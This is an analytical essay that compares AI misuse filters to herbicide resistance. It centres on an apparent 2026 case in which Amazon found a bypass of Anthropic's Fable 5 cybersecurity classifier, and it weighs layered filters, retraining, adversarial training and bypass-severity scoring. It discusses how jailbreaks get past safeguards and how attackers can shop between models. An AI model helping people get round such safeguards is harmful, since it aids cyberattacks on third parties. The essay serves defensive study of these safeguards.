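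The two sides were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. This history makes it hard to tell how much the bypass influenced the decision.

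Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass. AISI had broken every system in its published record, so the failure to find one here may mean that Fable 5's filter was unusually strong, or that the testers needed more time.

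Anthropic then tested whether the Amazon technique had unlocked anything dangerous. It found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company's first statement had mentioned the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities but not this demonstration.

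These comparisons are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else a more persistent attacker might have obtained with the technique. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result. However, the government published no evidence that the technique gave access to the model's more dangerous abilities.

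The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6* that the bypass was probably not a practical problem. He points out that defensive and offensive security work overlap heavily, because a person has to find a flaw before fixing or exploiting it. A filter can't block all the knowledge useful to attackers without also blocking defenders.

OpenAI likewise argues about its own models that a bypass that works on only one kind of request doesn't get an attacker very far, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each of 50 steps had an independent 90% chance of getting past the filter, all 50 would get past it only about 0.5% of the time. Attackers can improve those odds by retrying failed steps, but every retry takes time and may draw attention.

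Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The company says that what still got through wasn't detailed enough to help an attacker. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

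The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier would stop a variation on it. The repair also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a false positive usually means a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

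The case shows that a company can respond to a known bypass in less than three weeks, whereas weed scientists need years to develop a new herbicide. It doesn't show how far a bypass would spread in that time, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its public release. Few people could have copied the technique by then, and nobody could have used it on the model during the repair.

### The safety margin

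The Amazon technique got past the filter without reaching what the filter mainly exists to protect. Anthropic explains this by its "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Fable 5's classifiers block the first two categories, which include writing malicious software and breaking into systems, as well as the requests in the safety margin.

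A simple model shows how this can limit the damage from a bypass. Let *t* be the score at which the classifier blocks a request, and *h* the lowest score that a truly dangerous request receives. The safety margin is *h* − *t*. A bypass that lowers every score by *d* gets dangerous help only if

*d* > *h* − *t*

Suppose *h* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.4. A bypass that lowers scores by 0.2 moves a harmless request from 0.5 to 0.3, so the filter lets it through. The same bypass moves a dangerous request from 0.8 to 0.6, and the filter still blocks it. If *t* were 0.7, the dangerous request would get through.

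Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it reaches only the margin, and narrow if it unlocks a particular harmful ability. It considered every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June minor. But the model above assumes that a bypass lowers all scores by the same amount. A technique that works especially well on dangerous requests could cross the whole margin at once.

Attackers who get into the margin learn that they are making progress and can build on it, much as weakly resistant weeds can evolve stronger resistance in steps. But the company may also notice their progress and repair the filter before anyone gets dangerous help. Farmers seldom get a warning this useful, because scattered surviving weeds are easy to mistake for plants that the spray missed.

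A filter with a safety margin blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin larger than in any previous launch, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. According to Anthropic, the later Fable 5.1 blocks the same potentially risky exchanges but allows some searches for software vulnerabilities. Complaints from harmless users can therefore make a filter less strict even if attackers learn nothing new, which has no close parallel in weeds.

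### Is there a long record for a fixed filter?

Landau and colleagues could measure the decline in glyphosate's effectiveness because universities tested the same herbicide on the same kinds of weeds for 25 years. No AI company appears to have published a comparable series of tests on an unchanged filter. Companies keep revising their filters and the models behind them, and the people attacking them change too.

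Two records come closest to the glyphosate case. Anthropic's public challenge used a fixed filter and real attackers, but lasted a week. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained only once became less effective over nine months. This decline resembled glyphosate's but was much smaller. However, they simulated how often people used each bypass, and nobody was trying to evade that detector.

The other evidence compares different filters, and it shows the opposite trend from the glyphosate trials. AISI needed far longer to break the later of the two systems it tested, and testers found fewer serious bypasses per attempt in each successive version of Anthropic's filter. These results measure whether developers stayed ahead of attackers by changing the filter. Each individual filter could still have been getting weaker, as SpamAssassin's January 2007 release did even though the next release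 was better.

The measurements also differ. The weed trials recorded how much of a weed population a standard dose controlled. Red-teaming mostly records how long it takes to find the first bypass, so a filter could score well even if thousands of people used that bypass afterwards. To track a decline in the filter's effectiveness, a company would also need to know what share of harmful requests in real traffic got through, but the requests the filter misses are the hardest to count.

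A company could still track adaptation over time by keeping a copy of an old filter and testing it every month on newly discovered bypasses. Anthropic has instead compared several new classifiers on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. That is a sensible way to choose a better classifier, but it doesn't measure how people have adapted since those exchanges took place.

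## Which remedies for herbicide resistance carry over to AI filters?

For decades, weed scientists have recommended ways to slow herbicide resistance, but many farmers adopted them only after glyphosate began to fail. An AI company may be similarly tempted to rely on one filter while it works. A remedy from farming is useful to the company only if it works against the ways people bypass filters, and the company also needs a reason to pay for it.

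### Why farmers kept using glyphosate

Glyphosate use did not fall as resistance spread. Beckie, Flower and Ashworth (2020), in *Farming without Glyphosate?*, attribute this to its low price and the wide range of weeds it still kills. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues report that manufacturers have tried hard to find a herbicide with similar properties but have so far failed. Glyphosate's success made this harder by shrinking the market for other herbicides and slowing the search for new ones.

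Precautions against resistance are expensive. *The cost of implementing effective herbicide mixtures for resistance management* uses prices from Nebraska to find the cheapest ways to control at least 90% of a weed. For Palmer amaranth in maize, the costs in dollars per hectare were:

| Resistance already in the field | One effective herbicide | Two effective herbicides mixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7.41 | 15.44 |
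| To glyphosate or atrazine | little change | 24.70–25.32 |
| To both | 17.29 | 47.55 |

Before any weeds are resistant, the mixture costs an extra $8.03 a year. Resistance to glyphosate alone adds little to the cost of control, because the farmer can switch to atrazine, but resistance to both adds $9.88 a year. A mixture that prevented double resistance for ten years would pay for itself in that time only if double resistance would otherwise have appeared within about two years. The figures leave out lost harvests, which make precaution more worthwhile, but they help explain why few farmers double their herbicide bill before resistance appears.

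Farmers have even less incentive to hold back on glyphosate because each pays the full cost of doing so, while neighbours share the benefit because less resistance spreads to their fields through seed and pollen. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since a farmer's own practices predicted resistance in Illinois better than nearby infestations did.

Waiting has been costly. Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that glyphosate-resistant weeds cost Brazilian farmers about $1.34 billion in 2025, or roughly $52 per infested hectare, not counting lost yield. In reais, the estimated cost rose from 4.9 billion in 2017 to 7.5 billion in 2025. The dollar figure fell from $1.5 billion over the same period only because the real lost value.

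Many farmers have responded by planting crops that tolerate glyphosate and one or more older herbicides, such as glufosinate, dicamba or 2,4-D. This lets them spray a second herbicide over the growing crop, but weeds can adapt to that one too. In 117 of the 386 recorded cases of glyphosate resistance, the weeds also resisted herbicides with at least one other mode of action.

### Do AI companies have the same incentives?

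An AI company has some of the same reasons to put off precautions. A second filter costs money and may refuse more harmless requests, which customers notice at once. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers. A business that builds a product on the model may therefore prefer the less strict of two filters.

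AI companies have a weaker excuse for inaction in the cost of the filter itself than farmers have in the cost of herbicide. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model, whereas an effective mixture at least doubles a farmer's herbicide bill. An AI company also controls every conversation on its own service, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of separate landowners to act.

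Companies still depend on one another's safeguards, because someone refused by one model can try another. These safeguards are uneven. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal bypass, meaning one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Skilled attackers might spend less, so the gap between the models is more informative than the exact figures.

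Outside pressure can change these incentives. Australian cotton growers must follow strict rules on how they use glyphosate, and Beckie and colleagues credit those rules with preventing much resistance there. The suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a commercial reason to improve how it handles reports of bypasses, though an emergency order is a crude way to create that incentive.

### Layers that a bypass must all pass

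The closest equivalent of a herbicide mixture is a set of filters that each check the same request, any of which can block it. If layer *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of harmful requests and the layers' errors are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent. If all three miss the same requests, they still miss 10%, the same as one layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument for combining safety techniques, and warns that it fails when the techniques share weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

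A small overlap in what the layers miss removes most of the benefit. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests, including 1% that get past all three, and their other misses are independent. Together the layers miss about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent.

Researchers have begun to measure the overlap. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven safeguards on one open-weight model. For each pair, the researchers calculated φ, a correlation that is 0 when two safeguards' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. It was positive in all 15 pairs they could measure, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. If two layers each miss a share *m*, the share that both miss is

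*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10%, two independent layers would both miss 1% of harmful requests. That share rises to 3.7% when φ is 0.30 and to 7.8% when φ is 0.75, so a second layer still helps, but much less than it would if the layers were independent.

It is less clear whether companies could reduce the overlap by choosing more varied safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that nearly all of the correlations between safeguards' failures disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, perhaps because some attacks are hard for every safeguard to detect. The paper also examined two probes that were trained on the same examples and read the same model at different depths. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646 when the researchers attacked each probe separately, but this was only 0.026 above the baseline. We might have expected such similar probes to share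 many more weaknesses specific to them.

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to classification. Anthropic found that faults in the surrounding software can create bypasses even when the classifiers work perfectly. If every layer runs on the same software, one fault could disable them all.

How the layers are arranged also matters. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the second classifier sees only what the first check flags, so a harmful request that gets past the first check never reaches the second. This saves computing, but if each stage independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the system would miss 19%, which is why the first stage has to be so sensitive. A true mixture, in which every layer checks every request, avoids this problem but accumulates false positives. Three layers that each wrongly block 0.05% of requests could together wrongly block up to 0.15%.

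### Different filters at different companies

Variety between companies works differently from layers, because an attacker needs to get past only one company's filter. Suppose that five companies each serve a fifth of all users, and each company's filter has an independent 10% chance of falling to a universal bypass in a given year. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The expected share of users whose filter has failed is still 10%, the same as if all five companies shared one filter with a 10% chance of failing. A shared filter exposes either everyone or no one. With five filters, partial failures are more common, but the chance that all five fail together is only 1 in 100,000.

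Variety therefore helps when the damage depends on how many systems fail at once. If fraudsters can use only the chatbot they already have, giving each of five companies a different filter makes a disaster affecting every service much less likely. If one filter fails, the other four companies can also keep serving customers while the fifth repairs it.

Variety among filters does harm when a single success is enough. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can try all five companies, which raises the chance of finding a filter that lets the request through from 10% to 41%. Weeds can't try several fields in this way. Beckie and colleagues report that glyphosate-resistant canola has not selected for many resistant weeds in western Canada, because farmers there grow varied crops and most of their canola tolerates glufosinate instead. Resistance to glyphosate gives a weed little advantage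 in a field where the farmer uses a different herbicide.

Bypasses that transfer between filters remove much of the benefit of variety. Suppose that each bypass found for one filter has a fixed chance of also working on each of the others:

| Arrangement | At least one filter falls | Expected share of users exposed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One shared filter | 10% | 10% |
| Five filters, no transfer | 41% | 10% |
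| Five filters, 50% chance of transfer | 41% | 27% |
| Five filters, certain transfer | 41% | 41% |

If a bypass for one filter always works on the others, five filters are worse than one on both measures, because attackers can break all five by finding a bypass for any of them. FAR.AI's results suggest that transfer between weak and strong systems is far from certain. Hundreds of its attacks worked reliably on the two weakest models, but it found no universal bypass for the two strongest.

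These calculations assume that each filter is as likely to be broken as the shared one. If attackers split a fixed amount of effort evenly across the five filters, each filter faces a fifth of the attempts. Under the earlier discovery formula, each would then have about a 2.1% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken would be 10%, and the expected share of users exposed would drop to 2.1%. But defenders would also be splitting their effort, and five small teams might build weaker filters than one large team.

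For the most dangerous requests, strengthening the weakest filter is more useful than making filters different. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some companies already use. It says all the weaknesses it found belong to known classes of attack for which defences exist. Companies could meet such a standard with different designs, which would keep some of the benefit of variety.

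### Rotation, refuges and strict thresholds

Rotating through a fixed set of filters offers little benefit, because an attacker who knows how to get past one loses nothing by keeping the bypass until the company brings that filter back.

Choosing a filter at random for each request would be somewhat better. With five equally likely filters, a bypass that beats only one would take five attempts on average, and tasks that require many successful exchanges would become much harder. But if the company has five good filters, running all of them on suspicious requests gives more protection. Permanently replacing an old filter with a better one, by contrast, forces attackers to start again.

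Refuges, which are areas left unsprayed so that susceptible weeds survive and slow the spread of resistant ones, don't carry over at all. Ordinary requests don't slow the spread of bypasses, so leaving some AI use unfiltered would give attackers harmful help without making bypasses any rarer.

A company can still reduce the number of people who have a reason to look for a bypass by giving approved access to those whose legitimate work the filter blocks, such as people testing their employer's security. They then no longer need a bypass and have less reason to share one. This is an inference from how bypasses spread, and no study appears to have tested it.

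A strict threshold is like spraying weeds while they are small enough for the full dose to kill them. Both can stop weak forms of resistance before they build into stronger ones. Anthropic's safety margin applies this idea, but it also blocks harmless users. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers still blocked a large share of low-risk cybersecurity requests that the company would generally prefer to allow. A farmer who sprays properly doesn't have this problem, because the crop tolerates the herbicide.

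### Retraining a filter from a few examples

Early detection is more valuable for an AI filter than for a field, because the company can change the filter as soon as it finds a bypass. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a company could learn from a single example of a bypass. They showed each defence one successful example of each of six kinds of bypass. A language model then wrote many similar examples for the defence to learn from.

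The best defence was an input classifier retrained with generated examples. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate of familiar kinds of bypass more than 240-fold and that of new variants more than 15-fold. Retraining without generated examples left an average success rate of 12% across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated as many as they could. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

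The gap between 240 and 15 matters if people respond to a repair by altering the bypass. If the number of people using a bypass doubled every day, as in the earlier illustration, the number of successful uses would recover from a 15-fold drop in about four days, so the company would have to keep making repairs. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants themselves, and attackers who know how the company retrains might find more effective ones.

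Other studies have tested repeated updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed only two updates to reach its best performance against some familiar kinds of bypass, though others took longer. It kept most of its ability to classify ordinary prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter on a real service that its developers updated in six rounds. Each round fixed the problem that had prompted it. For example, the filter's score on one kind of political misinformation rose from 22 to 99 out of 100. The developers retrained it on all the old examples as well as the new ones, so it did not lose its ability to catch earlier threats, a danger also seen in the history of spam filters.

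On the same misinformation, AdaptiveGuard scored only 19. It updates when a prompt looks unfamiliar, and these prompts looked ordinary, so it never learned from them. Fast retraining doesn't help when nobody notices the bypass, whereas a farmer can eventually see the surviving weeds.

Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that rapid repair works best when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If one answer could cause a disaster, the company can't safely wait for an example.

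### Training against an evolving attacker

A company can also try to find new bypasses before attackers do. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) paired a filter with an automated attacker that keeps successful techniques and produces variations on them. The filter trains on the results, the attacker adapts to the improved filter, and the cycle repeats. The defender deliberately speeds up the kind of selection that weeds undergo in a sprayed field, but keeps it under its own control.

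The final filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets, compared with 89.0% for the best existing filter in the study. A filter trained on a fixed, equally large collection of examples from the strongest version of the attacker caught 89.6%. This is good evidence that continued adaptation helped, beyond the benefit of more or better training data.

The researchers also tested families of attacks that they had left out of training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% against an early filter to 26% against the final one. When training used an attacker that didn't evolve, the rate fell only to 49%.

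Qi and colleagues disguised harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones and trained the filter on both, so that it wouldn't learn to treat every strange-looking request as harmful. The filter allowed 80% of one set of harmless but borderline questions, and nearly all ordinary ones. It allowed 59% of the borderline questions when trained without the disguised harmless prompts, and only 25% when trained without any harmless prompts.

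An automated attacker may also miss weaknesses that people would find. Anthropic warns that developers who rely only on machine-generated tests can end up with a filter that handles little else, and says regular testing by people remains essential.

### The case for safety by coevolution

A few AI researchers want to make this kind of cycle the basis of AI safety in general. *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "safe-by-coevolution", in which an AI system's safeguards keep learning from real and simulated attacks. The paper bases this approach on the immune system, which learns from exposure to disease. Chaochao Lu co-wrote both this paper and *DARWIN*.

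*R²AI* (2025), the longer version of the proposal, describes a fast model that screens requests and learns quickly from new attacks, and a slower, more capable model that handles difficult cases. A "safety wind tunnel" attacks both models and checks whether they respond safely. If the system does something unacceptable, its operators stop it and rebuild it from an earlier version they trust.

The argument for lasting safety is a proof by induction. Let *A*ₜ be the system after update *t*, and *M* the set of systems that count as safe. The proof assumes that some starting system is in *M*, and that

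if *A*ₜ is in *M*, then *A*ₜ₊₁ is in *M*

It follows that every later system is safe. The proof is valid, but nearly everything we would want to know is already in its second assumption. Developers usually can't be certain that an update is safe. If each update has an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 100 updates all do so is about 37%.

The proof also defines safety as a property of the system, but a system's safety can change when its attackers do. Attackers may find a new way past a filter that blocks every known bypass, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. To cover such cases, *M* would have to include resistance to attacks that nobody has invented, which makes even the starting assumption hard to verify.

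Sun and colleagues report no experiments. In their conference slides, they describe the approach as having low defence costs and being resilient across all levels of risk, but nothing in the proposal demonstrates this. *DARWIN* supports their view that training against a changing attacker produces a better filter, but its results also show that unfamiliar attacks can still succeed after many rounds.

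The immune system is an awkward model for the worst risks, as Sun and colleagues partly admit. A population can survive a new disease that kills some of its members, but a single catastrophic AI failure might be irreversible. Restoring an earlier version of the system would not take back instructions that someone has already used. The proposal is most convincing for harms that a company can detect and repair.

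### Watching accounts and sharing reports

Most attackers fail many times before they succeed, but a filter that judges each request separately doesn't use those failures as evidence. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and the filter flags 20% of them. The attacker will almost certainly get at least five flags. If the false-positive rate is 0.05%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more.

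The real difference is probably smaller. False positives cluster among people such as security researchers, and attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts. But reviewing an account's history can catch someone the filter missed, and Anthropic uses this kind of monitoring alongside its classifiers. Monitoring can also limit the spread of a bypass if the company closes accounts that share it, much as cleaning farm machinery limits the spread of weed seeds.

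Outside researchers can find bypasses that monitoring misses, but they need somewhere to report them. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity bypasses of that model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that the programme pays nothing and covers a narrow range of bypasses, while most other AI companies exclude bypasses from such programmes. Anthropic lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing, and report the same bypass to other companies. Reporting to other companies is especially useful when a bypass works on several companies' filters, because one discovery can prompt repairs to each of them.

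### Scoring how serious a bypass is

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to fix first. The Fable 5 case showed how hard this can be, as CNAS (2026), an American think tank, still described the severity of that bypass as contested two weeks after the government's order. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and adds up scores on four questions:

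- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker learn the technique?

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A bypass that offers attackers nothing new gets CJS-0 regardless of the other answers, so the same bypass can score differently over time. A bypass that let an AI find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score CJS-0 today.

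The scale is more informative than a count of bypasses, which would be like counting resistant weed species without measuring how much land they cover. Its weak point is the first question, what the bypass adds, because the company that built the model may be the one judging it, and a zero ends the scoring. By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't find, so it would probably score CJS-0.

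The draft also doesn't directly score whether a bypass works on other companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an alternative scoring system, bases 25% of its score on the share of companies affected and 15% on the share of models affected. The rest depends on the range of subjects and how dangerous the answers are. Using both systems would give a better idea of how far the damage could spread.

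### Controls that do not depend on the filter

Farmers can also use methods that kill weeds whether or not they resist herbicides, such as ploughing, growing cover crops and collecting weed seed at harvest. Beckie and colleagues used a computer model of grain farming in southern Australia without glyphosate. In the model, grain farming remained profitable when farmers consistently combined several such methods with strong pre-emergence herbicides, although keeping the number of weed seeds in the soil low was difficult. Many Australian farmers, however, gave up ploughing to protect their soil from erosion.

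One comparable control for an AI company is to limit who can use a model. Two people may request the same test of a computer network, one with the owner's permission and one without, and a filter may be unable to distinguish them by the text alone. For this reason, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, and says it will block many professional security tasks on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users. Bypassing Fable 5's filter does not give anyone an approved account, but attackers could steal one or lie about their purpose. Careful checks would also exclude some people with legitimate needs.

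Another control is to leave dangerous material out of the model's training data, so that bypassing the filter exposes less of it. But a capable model may work out much of what its developers removed, and it may also be less useful to defenders without that knowledge.

Removing material from the training data is still attractive for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off a separate filter. Restoring the missing knowledge takes more work than that, though an attacker could retrain the model or supply the information in a prompt.

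Society can also prepare for harmful AI assistance that gets past every safeguard. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for more work on measures outside the model that address particular uses or harms. For example, if a software company repairs a flaw before attackers exploit it, bypassing a model's filter to find the same flaw helps an attacker much less. The repair protects users who install it in time, whichever model the attacker used, even one with no filter.
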